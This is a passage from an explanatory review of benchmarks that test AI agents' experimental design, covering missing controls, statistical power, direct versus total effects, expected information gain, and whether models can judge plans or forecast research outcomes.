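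To score a run, GPT-5.2 breaks the agent's conclusion and the paper's into single claims and matches them to calculate precision, recall and F1.

Four agents attempted each task three times, mostly in August 2025. The best, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4, had an average F1 of 46.7 out of 100. Scores varied widely between runs. On the passage-position task, OpenHands with o4-mini averaged 57.0, with a standard deviation of 40.5. The published results don't include the much stronger models that have come out since.

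Wang and colleagues also rated each task from 1 to 3 for how easily confounds could make a simple experiment misleading. The table gives the average F1 score for each rating, calculated from the scores they report for each task.

| Agent | Low risk of confounds (7 tasks) | Moderate risk (16 tasks) | High risk (7 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 63.5 | 47.4 | 28.5 |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 65.4 | 41.3 | 19.8 |
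| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 64.6 | 34.9 | 18.0 |
| OpenHands (o4-mini) | 50.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 |

All four agents did much worse on the high-risk tasks, which most need careful controls. But some of the drop may come from longer tasks rather than poor controls. Six of the seven low-risk tasks have the lowest rating for the number of steps in the design, and none of the high-risk tasks do.

### The medical racial-bias case

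Wang and colleagues' main example of a missing control comes from a study of racial bias in medical predictions. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, started with 200 published patient cases. They had a language model remove any mention of race from each case and then insert the label white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, producing four versions that were meant to differ only in the label. GPT-3.5-turbo then wrote ten full medical reports for each version, including the expected cost and length of stay.

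The model predicted a higher cost for the white version of a patient than for the Black version in 59% of comparisons, and a longer stay in 58.5%.

According to Wang and colleagues, all four agents skipped the removal step and added labels to notes that still held other racial cues. If a note mentions that the patient grew up in Lagos, adding "Black" repeats what the note already suggests, while adding "white" gives the model conflicting signals. The label changes the patient's apparent race less than it should, so a real bias could look smaller or disappear. Claude Code and OpenHands with GPT-5 scored zero on this task in every run. Codex averaged 10.5, and OpenHands with o4-mini averaged 34.2.

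However, an agent's report in the paper's appendix contradicts part of this account. The agent wrote that it had redacted racial and ethnic cues from the notes of 100 patients "to ensure race was the only variable". It then tried five labels on each note and found no significant differences. The redaction may have been incomplete, but at least one agent seems to have planned the control that all of them reportedly missed.

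A different design choice may explain why that agent found nothing. Yang and colleagues had noticed that direct requests for medical predictions set off the model's safeguards, so they asked for full reports. The agent asked for the numbers directly. Only 182 of its 500 requests produced usable answers, or about 36 per label, compared with 2,000 reports per label in the original study. About 80% of its comparisons within a patient were exact ties. This experiment could easily have missed the bias even with a perfect control.

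The answer key is also inconsistent. In one place, Wang and colleagues give the correct finding as a link between demographic attributes and recommendations for more expensive procedures, along with differences in how the model perceived patients. That isn't the original study's main finding, but the benchmark's website does list the higher costs for white patients. If the judge used the first wording, an agent that found the cost difference could have lost points. The case illustrates well why the removal step matters, but the zero scores are weak evidence that agents can't think of that step.

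### Planning errors and reasonable alternatives

On the benchmark's website, Wang and colleagues attribute 73.6% of errors to planning, 17.8% to analysis, 5.6% to execution and 3.0% to implementation. A language model proposed the cause of each error, and the researchers reviewed its proposals.

The share of errors attributed to planning is probably too high. Using a different method from the paper counted as a planning error, even if the method was sound. The instructions also told the model to check for planning errors before analysis errors. If an agent used an unusual but valid design and then misread the results, the model would probably have recorded a planning error.

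Wang and colleagues checked how many of the agents' claims that were counted as wrong were reasonable alternatives to the published finding. Depending on the agent, only 4.5% to 10.9% were, while 76.4% to 95.0% either contradicted the finding or didn't address the question. This suggests that the benchmark rarely penalises a good discovery. But a claim that contradicts the paper isn't always false. An agent that found no racial bias may have correctly described the answers it collected, especially if it used a later version of GPT-3.5-turbo than the original study did.

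### Direct and total effects

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), released in November, uses simulated systems of variables that influence each other and an outcome, Y. The agent has to find which variables affect Y directly and by how much. The right answer is known because the builders wrote the equations.

Suppose the hidden equations are

X2 = 0.5 × X1 + noise

Y = 0.8 × X2 + noise.

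The table shows the average results of three experiments.

| Experiment | Change in X1 | Change in X2 | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise X1 and leave X2 free | +1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Raise X1 and hold X2 fixed | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise X2 and hold X1 fixed | 0 | +1 | +0.8 |

The total effect of X1 on Y is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, but its direct effect is zero, which can only be seen by holding X2 fixed. The uncontrolled experiment correctly measures the total effect, but it would be a mistake to report that as the direct effect.

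When there are several paths, the effect along each one is the product of its coefficients, and the total effect is the sum over all paths. If X1 also had a direct effect of −0.4 on Y, it would cancel the effect through X2. An agent that varied X1 without holding X2 fixed would then see no change in Y and might wrongly drop X1 from its list of causes.

The distraction filter has the same structure, with the filter as X1, input length as X2 and accuracy as Y. In the invented figures, the filter's total effect was four points and its direct effect was one. A team needs the total effect to decide whether to use the filter, and the direct effect to support a paper's claim that the filter works by picking out the right passages.

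### How many samples does a control need?

Even a well-controlled experiment can miss an effect if it is too small. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, Liu, Peng and colleagues use

n = 16σ² / δ²,

where n is the number of samples per condition, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting.

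The 16 in the formula is rounded up from 15.7. The difference between two averages of n samples each has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To reach 80% power, the true effect δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is the significance threshold of 1.96 plus the 0.84 needed to clear it 80% of the time. Solving δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/n) for n gives 15.7σ²/δ².

If σ is 1, detecting an effect of 0.4 takes 100 samples per condition, and detecting 0.2 takes 400. Holding the other variables fixed also reduces the noise. Suppose the noise in X2 and the noise in Y each have a variance of 1. If X2 varies freely, its noise adds 0.8² = 0.64 to the variance of Y, and detecting an effect of 0.4 takes 164 samples per condition instead of 100.

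The formula also applies to repeated training runs. If a system's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds, detecting the filter's one-point lead takes 36 runs per condition.

### Good conclusions from good data

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, each sample uses part of the agent's budget. The agent can observe the system as it normally runs, or use more of the budget on an experiment that sets chosen variables to chosen values. The variables have random names, so a model can't use prior knowledge to infer their roles.

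The default budget is generous. Liu, Peng and colleagues wrote a simple statistical program that screens the variables and then runs one controlled test for each candidate. With the default budget, it found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials. With a fifth of that budget, it succeeded in only 60.

In a test that separated design from interpretation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received ready-made data for 15 systems. It identified exactly the right causes in 14 systems when the data came from experiments that held the other candidate causes fixed, and in 9 when the experiments let them vary. Both versions contained the same amount of data, and the model could have obtained more.

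So this model could usually draw the right conclusion from good evidence, but it often failed to notice or fix a missing control. With only 15 systems, the difference between the two versions is uncertain. Even if all five changes were in the same direction, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

When the model had to collect its own data, it rarely chose good controls. In another test, Liu, Peng and colleagues gave it the true causal structure and asked only for the size of each effect. The model ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts.

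They then traced the errors in 3,779 episodes across 13 models and attributed 94.5% of them to steps before the final inference. Agents had failed to test a variable, tested it without a control, used too few samples or stopped while the evidence was still inconclusive. Uncontrolled tests accounted for 1% of errors in systems where no variable acted on Y through another, compared with 44% in systems where some did, as in the chain above.

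The 94.5% figure probably exaggerates the problem because it is based only on experiments. These systems have no hidden variables, so an agent can also find direct effects from observations alone by using regression to adjust for the other variables. If an agent correctly ruled most candidates in or out this way but misread one result, the mistake would count as a variable the agent never tested. The figure also pools very different models and budgets, so it isn't an error rate for any particular agent.

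### More budget, smaller purchases and written instructions

Liu, Peng and colleagues tried several ways to improve an agent without changing the model. When they gave it 125 times the budget, the share of systems in which it found exactly the right causes rose from 17% to 78%. But it ran controlled experiments only at the largest budget, and in just 15% of episodes. At the starting budget, 90% of its errors came from never testing a variable and 6% from testing one without a control. At the largest budget, those shares were 0% and 81%, though there were only 16 errors.

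They conclude that the agent succeeded by testing more candidates rather than by testing them properly. That may be too harsh. An uncontrolled experiment gives the right answer when a variable has no indirect path to Y, and regression is more reliable with a large set of observations. Results from giving the agent basic statistical tools support the regression explanation. With the tools, the agent did better at the default budget than it had without them at 125 times that budget, mainly by analysing observations, which use little of the budget. It still ran almost no controlled experiments.

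Limiting how many samples the agent could buy at once had a larger effect on its experiments. The share of episodes with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%, and the success rate from 21% to 64%. The best limit was 7 samples, close to the 6.58 given by the power formula. Liu, Peng and colleagues argue that the limit supplied a decision about sample size that the agent wasn't making for itself. But they could set the limit so well because they knew the noise and the smallest possible effect, both of which a researcher would have to estimate from pilot runs.

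Written instructions also helped. With a five-step procedure in the prompt, three models went from running no controlled experiments to running between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode. Their success rates were 87%, 73% and 40%. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% without the procedure.

Liu, Peng and colleagues take this to mean that instructions can teach the behaviour but not the underlying ability. The other results make that interpretation less clear. Two more models ran controlled experiments without being told to, but they succeeded only 60% and 53% of the time, less often than two of the three models given the procedure. Running controlled experiments is evidently not enough to succeed, whether or not a model was told to run them. All these percentages are consistent with testing each model on 15 systems, so GPT-6 Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 80%.

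Neither a model's size nor its price predicted its results well. On a harder set of systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded 91% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 36%, although the two models were tested on different systems.

### Right answers with the wrong causes

An agent can also predict an outcome correctly without understanding what causes it. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents study one simulated crystal and predict the frequency of another that followed the same hidden equations. They scored the prediction separately from the causal links the agents proposed.

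When GPT-5.2 had only observations of systems with six variables, it predicted 92% of the frequencies correctly, but the links it proposed had an F1 of 0.47. When it could also run experiments, it predicted 80% correctly, but the F1 for the links rose to 0.80. A benchmark that scored only the predictions would have ranked the observation-only version higher, even though it identified the links less accurately. Similarly, a machine learning team can improve a model's accuracy but credit the wrong component.

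Yang, Zhang and colleagues also found that agents often settled on an explanation too early. Failed runs ended with a hypothesis that didn't fit the agent's own data and with about half of the experiment budget unused. Successful runs left about as much unused, so unused budget alone doesn't indicate failure. Asking the agent to check its hypothesis against the data raised its accuracy on systems with four variables from 48% to 60%. With roughly 50 systems, that gain could be due to chance.

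### Newer models in harder simulated worlds

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), released in October, uses less tidy simulated problems. In its main test, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has fallen. The agent can run 15 experiments on about 25 adjustable settings to find the cause and recommend a fix. Some settings improve the reported outcome without improving the real one, and some have the opposite effect to what the observations suggest. The table shows results for five of the 12 models on 54 systems. A working fix recovers at least 90% of the best possible improvement.

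| Model | Changed a relevant setting on its own | Also in the helpful direction | Tried a working fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 59% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% |

The two GPT-6 models almost always isolated a relevant setting. Their failed answers most often lacked a second setting or the right dose. Across all agents, those that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so the main difficulty for the GPT-6 models, too, was finding the right experiment.

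The first column may underrate some agents because Chen and colleagues counted a test only if the agent changed a single setting. An agent can also vary several settings in a balanced pattern across experiments and separate their effects afterwards. This could explain why Claude Opus 5.5 isolated a relevant setting much less often than GPT-6 Astra but tried a working fix almost as often. A few good guesses would produce the same figures.

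Changing one thing at a time can also fail, as can ablations that remove one component at a time. In some of the systems, two settings work mainly in combination, so changing either one alone does little. GPT-6 Astra fixed 61% of these systems and Claude Opus 5.5 only 3%. In others, two separate causes each explain part of the loss. No model fixed more than 6% of them, and agents rarely recommended fixes for both causes.

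Some of these failures come from missing information rather than poor design. Agents in this test normally see only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full history, the share of systems that it both fixed and explained correctly rose from 41% to 56%. They also ran a simple program that ranked the settings by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them. It fixed 51% of the systems, while GPT-6 Astra fixed 53% on average. The program kept all of its data in memory, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the model, but it suggests that a basic search strategy is enough for many of these problems.

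### From simulated variables to real experiments

The power formula and the distinction between direct and total effects apply to real machine learning research with little change. By the formula, a team that has compute for only five seeds per condition can reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, that is about 2.7 points, far more than the filter's one-point lead.

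Missing controls are also common in accounts of real automated research. *Agon* (2026) describes a system that carries out research projects at scale. It reports that the system tested models with different numbers of episodes and ways of normalising scores, then compared the results as if the conditions had been the same. The system also left out controls and some combinations of conditions. A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), argues that research agents check that an experiment ran and that a number changed, but rarely check that only the tested variable differed. It adds that they often omit power analysis. Zhang and colleagues, who audited agent-written papers, call experimental rigor the agents' biggest weakness.

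These accounts make it less likely that the failures are just a product of artificial tests. But they don't measure how often a missing control leads to a wrong conclusion, and most of the systems they describe ran on models older than GPT-6 Astra.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) objects that simulated worlds sacrifice realism. For controls, the most important difference from real research is that the simulation lists the variables. An agent in *Causal Discovery Bench* knows that X2 exists and only has to think of holding it fixed. Nobody tells a team testing a new filter that input length is a variable, so the team has to think of the random-drop control unprompted. A model could score 100% on the simulated task and still miss that control.

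Holding a variable fixed is also harder in a real model than in the simulator, where setting X2 to zero affects other variables only through the equations. In a real model, the control itself can introduce a confound. For example, masking irrelevant text to isolate the effect of length introduced one.

*Causal Discovery Bench* also uses only linear equations, so a variable's direct effect is the same regardless of the other variables' values. In real systems, effects often depend on those values. For example, the gain from removing a distracting passage depends on how many others remain. An agent that assumes constant effects could run a perfectly controlled test at one setting and draw the wrong conclusion about another.

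Some of the differences make the simulated tasks harder than real research. Random names prevent a model from using its background knowledge, and in *ACED* the settings have realistic names but random causal roles, so that knowledge can mislead. In real research, a model that knows the literature on long inputs might think of the length control immediately. Researchers can also switch off a component directly in real code, but a model can only observe some of the variables in *Causal Discovery Bench*.

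A test could have a known answer and still require the agent to notice the confound. The builder could take real training code and add a component that does nothing, but make the switch that turns it on also double the number of training steps. The agent would have to explain the resulting gain without being given a list of possible causes. If it credited the component, it would have failed to control for training steps. The builder could vary how well the link was hidden, from a clearly named setting to a side effect several files away. The test would still cover only confounds the builder had thought of.

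## Why is a design hard to judge before it is run?

When a research team decides what to run next, it has to judge designs on paper, without knowing the right answer. This is harder than grading a design for a test, where the test builder knows the answer and can check whether the design leads to it.

### Expected information gain

One measure of an experiment's value is its expected information gain, the average amount by which its result should reduce uncertainty. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits the idea to Lindley (1956). Rainforth, Foster and colleagues explain in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) that the calculation needs a prior, which is what the researcher believes before the experiment, and a simulator, which gives the probability of each result under each hypothesis.

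If a yes-or-no hypothesis has probability p of being true, the uncertainty about it in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when the answer is certain.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the distraction filter picks the right passages to drop, and the experiment compares the filter with dropping passages at random. The test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and the team starts with a 50% belief in the hypothesis. The chance of a positive result is then 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5%. A positive result would raise the team's belief to 0.40 / 0.425 = 94%, which leaves 0.32 bits of uncertainty. A negative result would lower it to 0.10 / 0.575 = 17%, which leaves 0.67 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.425 × 0.32 + 0.575 × 0.67 = 0.52 bits. The team started with 1 bit, so the expected gain is 0.48 bits.

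A team that starts out 95% confident has only 0.29 bits of uncertainty to remove. A positive result would raise its confidence to 99.7%, and a negative one would lower it only to 80%, so the expected gain is 0.09 bits. The negative result would leave the team less certain than before, although the gain averaged over both results can't be negative.

| Belief before the test | Expected information gain |
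|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12 bits |
| 30% | 0.43 bits |
| 50% | 0.48 bits |
| 70% | 0.39 bits |
| 95% | 0.09 bits |

### Beliefs, noise and equally good designs

Because the value of a test depends on the prior, two competent reviewers can disagree about the same plan without either making a mistake. A reviewer who has read that filters help mainly by shortening the input will start from a different belief than one who hasn't. But the table suggests that moderate disagreements matter little, since the value stays between 0.39 and 0.48 bits for priors between 30% and 70%. The prior becomes important when one reviewer thinks the question is nearly settled.

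Noise can matter much more. If the standard deviation across seeds is 1.5 points, the example needs 36 runs per condition to reach 80% power. With five runs per condition, the power is about 18% and the expected gain is 0.03 bits. If the standard deviation were 0.5 points, five runs would give a power of about 89% and an expected gain of 0.60 bits. The written plan is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who doesn't know the noise can't tell which applies. A small pilot experiment would help, but then the team would no longer be judging the design before running anything.

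Several designs can also be equally good. At a prior of 50%, a lenient test with 95% power and a 20% false-positive rate gives exactly as much information as the stricter test above, though many reviewers would still object to the 20%. If the team's prior is 95%, the lenient test gives more information, 0.12 bits against 0.09.

Gaps in the reference mainly affect scores based on matching a design against it, and the size of the effect varies between benchmarks. AblationBench's reference seemed to omit few valuable ablations, but AAAR-1.0's may have omitted many necessary experiments.

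### Plans change once the work begins

The best second experiment often depends on the first result. Suppose the team starts at 50% and plans to run the same test twice. The repeat is worth 0.32 bits after a negative result but only 0.11 bits after a positive one, in which case the team would probably do better to test something else. Rainforth and colleagues note that choosing each experiment in light of earlier results is usually more effective than fixing them all at the start. A benchmark that asks for a complete list of experiments in advance can't reward a model for adapting to results unless it lets the model write a plan with branches.

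A plan that looks sound may also turn out to be impractical or disappointing. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports a study in which 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea for language research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24 of the ideas and human experts had written 19. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea scored the finished projects. On a ten-point scale, the average effectiveness score of the AI ideas fell from 6.0 on paper to 4.1 after execution, while that of the human ideas stayed at 4.8.

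The human ideas' scores fell less than the AI ideas' scores after execution, so the difference can't be explained by reviewers being harsher about finished papers than about proposals alone. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, so the ratings of the proposals were a poor guide to the results, at least for these ideas. With so few projects, the human ideas' lead after execution was not statistically significant.

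Few ideas proved infeasible. Only one participant found an idea too vague to carry out, but the ideas had been chosen to fit into three months. Smaller changes were common, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports about three per project. Si and colleagues let researchers change details such as datasets and baselines, but not the proposed method. Those details are a large part of experiment design, so the experiments that researchers ran differed somewhat from the ones reviewers had seen in the original plan.

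### How BoxingGym scores experiments

In a simulated world, a benchmark can calculate expected information gain directly. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes ten such worlds, built from scientific models. In one, a disease spreads at an unknown rate and the agent chooses when to count the infected. Whatever the rate, a very early count finds almost nobody infected and a very late one finds almost everybody, so the agent learns more about the rate by counting at some time in between.

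The value of a design d usually has no simple formula, so Gandhi and colleagues estimate it by simulation:

gain(d) ≈ average over n of log [ p(yₙ | θₙ, d) / average over m of p(yₙ | θₘ, d) ].

The program draws a possible infection rate θₙ, simulates a count yₙ, and calculates how likely that count is under θₙ. It then divides this likelihood by the average likelihood of the same count under many other possible rates. If the count is about equally likely under all of them, the ratio is close to 1, its logarithm is close to zero, and the experiment reveals little about the infection rate.

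An agent's score is its regret, or how far the value of its chosen experiment falls short of the best of 100 random designs. This gives credit for any informative experiment, whether or not a published paper used it, and separates the choice of experiment from the conclusion. Of the six models tested, GPT-4o had the lowest regret. Qwen2.5-32B had higher regret even though it predicted some of the worlds well, so good predictions didn't guarantee good choices of experiment.

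Background knowledge did not reliably help. Models often predicted better when the prompt hid what the world represented, sometimes because the description had led them to make a strong assumption they never revised. In a world about choices between immediate and delayed rewards, their errors grew as they ran more experiments. All six models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

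The score has some weaknesses. The best of 100 random designs may be far from the best possible one when there are many options. The calculation also uses the true form of the equations, which the agent doesn't know. An agent that sensibly runs an experiment to check that form could get a poor score, because the calculation treats the form as known. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) left out two of the ten worlds, in which a language model helps simulate human participants, on the grounds that they test a language model's preferences and not the discovery of a mechanism. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't account for the cost of experiments, which matters a great deal when one training run costs a hundred times as much as another.

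### Why machine learning research lacks such a model

To calculate the value of a real machine learning experiment, a team would need a list of the possible explanations, a probability for each, and the probability of every result under each explanation. This is realistic for narrow problems such as tuning hyperparameters, where a common method, Bayesian optimization, is a special case of this approach. But for a question such as why a new system works better, nobody can list every possible explanation in advance.

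A missing explanation can make a bad design look good. Suppose the team's model allows only two possibilities, that the filter picks the right passages or that it does nothing. Switching the filter off then seems an excellent test, even though it can't rule out input length, a confound the team left out of the model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes the general problem that, with a wrong model, the calculation can favour designs that only appear informative. Rainforth and colleagues accept that rules of thumb may work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

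With enough data in a standard format, a model can be trained to help choose experiments, as one study in biology did. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, collected about 96,000 hypotheses from published experiments, such as whether a given drug lowers the activity of a given gene in a given type of cell. They trained a small open model, Ibis0, to estimate the probability that each was true, and used those estimates to choose experiments by expected information gain. This yielded about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as asking a leading general model to choose. The two approaches differed in both the model and the method of choosing, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

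Without this training, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could rank the hypotheses moderately well, but their probabilities scored no better than a constant guess of 50%. This is a serious problem because the approach uses the probabilities themselves in its calculation. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed on a sensible scale, but it lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. A similar tool for machine learning would therefore probably need its own large collection of experiments.

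### Can models spot an unsound plan?

In the meantime, an agent or its supervisor has to rely on judgment. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgment on 1,099 plans taken from ICLR submissions whose reviewers largely agreed about soundness. Of these submissions, 641 were rated high and 458 low. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each submission and left out the results. Twelve models then decided whether each plan was sound, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict one that told them to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong.

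| Model and prompt | Low-rated plans rejected | High-rated plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 26.0% | 91.8% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 80.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 64.6% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 28.2% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 72.2% | 66.4% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved 74% of the low-rated plans. The strict prompt cut this to 19.9%, but the models then rejected most of the good plans too. The average of the two columns barely changed, from 59% to 58%, so the strict prompt mostly made the models reject more plans without making them better at telling good plans from low-rated ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, whose average rose from 63% to 69%.

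The ICLR reviewers had read the whole paper, including the results, so some low ratings may reflect flaws that no one could have found in the plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results, one researcher per plan. The models with the standard prompt still approved 64.8% of the plans that these researchers judged unsound.

People also find it hard to recognise a sound study from its plan. The reported percentages imply that the researchers agreed with the ICLR rating on 260 of the 327 plans, or about 80%. They rejected 92% of the low-rated plans but also 42% of the high-rated ones. Their average accuracy across the two groups was 75%, compared with 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model on the same plans, though much of that gap could be due to chance. People tend to reject too many plans, while models with a standard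 prompt tend to approve too many.

The models did respond to obvious flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 high-rated plans so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It was much less sensitive to subtle flaws, and a missing control is usually subtle. None of the models tested is newer than GPT-5.4, so current models may do better.

### Can models predict which proposals researchers prefer?

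*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a broader kind of judgement, about proposals for experimental AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, each in response to a question such as why a defence that does well on benchmarks fails in real use. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and the model being tested has to predict which one that researcher preferred.

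Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the preferences 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, but the gap between the models and the researchers is probably real.

Part of the difficulty is that the models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, although both people and models had instructions not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same setup as the 60%, Fable 5 got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing.

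A fair objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had long to think. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models wrote at most a few thousand tokens per comparison. Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, so more reasoning might help it further, although most other models did not improve this way. The researchers might also have preferred different proposals if they had spent a day on each.

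The human figure also depends heavily on which pairs are selected. Before the discussions, and without the filters for confidence and score gaps, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently, and 17% from one researcher misreading the proposal. The disagreements about facts are direct evidence that judgments of a plan depend on prior beliefs.

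Nobody ran the proposed experiments. TASTE therefore measures whether a model shares researchers' preferences, and not whether those preferences pick out better research.

### Can anyone forecast the results?

If a model could predict what an experiment would find, it could judge many plans without running them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models two competing methods from the same paper and asked which had scored higher on most of the paper's benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, their main model.

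Off-the-shelf models such as o3 and GPT-4.1 scored about 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, a version of GPT-4.1 that could also search older papers reached 77%. On 45 pairs from language research, it scored 64.4% and a majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%, a difference of only seven pairs. On 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had implemented, the trained system scored 63.6%.

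The comparison with guessing slightly understates how well the off-the-shelf models did. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the order of the methods swapped, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, while one that guessed once per question and kept the same answer after the swap would score 50%.

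*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used the same scoring rule on a larger collection of 11,488 pairs, built from public leaderboards for language tasks. It kept 869 pairs for testing and trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The table groups the test pairs by the gap between the two scores, measured in standard deviations of that leaderboard's scores.

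| Model | Gap of about 1 | About 2 | About 3 | All test pairs | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 70.9% | 85.6% | 84.6% | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 61.9% | 61.3% | 56.0% | 61.1% | 46.0% |

The trained model beat GPT-5 easily on language tasks but had no advantage in other fields, such as speech and chemistry. The pairs from those fields were harder, partly because Mule and colleagues had not removed those with close results, and GPT-5 also did worse on them. But the trained model's score fell 31 points and GPT-5's only 15, so much of what the trained model had learned was probably specific to language research.

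Both studies use published scores, so a method may have won only because its authors tuned it better. A model that correctly predicts such a win has learned something about papers as well as about methods. Leaderboard scores are also hard to compare because separate teams obtained them under different conditions.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, avoided this by running the experiments. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed and implemented changes to working solutions for eight past machine learning competitions. Five models then predicted the new score from the old code, the idea and the changes to the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the 269 ideas analysed. Its R² was 0.49, meaning that its predictions and the results shared about half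 of their variance. Models can therefore now forecast some results without special training, though this study's tasks differ from those of Wen and colleagues.

The 82% may be somewhat inflated. Bansal and colleagues asked that half of the ideas be designed to lower the score, and a deliberately harmful change is probably easier to recognise than a promising idea that fails. Many other ideas changed the score so little that the direction may have depended on how the data happened to be split. Accuracy also varied widely by task. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 on detecting toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

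The five models in Bansal and colleagues' study predicted changes that were, if anything, too large. Bansal and colleagues conclude instead that the models underestimate large changes, because a line fitted to the predictions against the actual changes has a slope below 1 (0.61 for Opus 5.5). But an ideal forecaster with incomplete information would also have a slope below 1, since it would predict the average of the outcomes it considers possible. Its slope would equal R², whereas all five models had slopes above their R². Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.49, so when it predicted a change, the actual change was on average about 0.49 / 0.61 = 80% of that size.

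Watching the start of a run doesn't remove the uncertainty either. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 20% of real training runs, along with their settings and code. On smooth curves, the best model's forecast error was about 66% lower than the error from repeating the last value. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, the reduction was only 43%. No method reliably identified runs that would later fail.

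### A likely winner is not the same as an informative test

Even a perfect forecast of which method will win wouldn't show which experiment to run. Expected information gain can also be written as

gain = uncertainty about the result − uncertainty that would remain if the true explanation were known.

The second term is noise. An experiment is worth running only if its result is uncertain and the competing explanations predict different results. The table applies this to two explanations of why the filter helps, which the team considers equally likely. Either the filter picks the right passages, or it helps only by shortening the input.

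| Comparison | Chance of a positive result if selection matters | If only length matters | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system against the old one | 99% | 99% | 0 bits |
| One seed against another, same system | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Filter against random dropping, 36 runs each | 80% | 5% | 0.48 bits |
| Filter against random dropping, 5 runs each | 18% | 5% | 0.03 bits |

A model that forecasts winners would be most confident about the first comparison, which can't separate the two explanations. A model that picks the comparison with the least predictable result would choose the second, which is pure noise. Only the third is a good test, and a model can identify it only by predicting the result separately under each explanation. Igoe and colleagues used predictions of this kind in biology. The studies by Wen, Mule and Bansal and their colleagues test only predictions of the outcome.

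Outcome forecasts are still useful for deciding which runs to skip, and *TasteVal* treats forecasting as a way to save compute for experiments whose results are uncertain. But a confident forecast may be wrong, and an agent that skipped every run it could confidently forecast would never discover which of those forecasts were mistaken. It would also miss the surprising results in those runs, which are often the most informative.

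## How do models compare with experts when their experiments are run?

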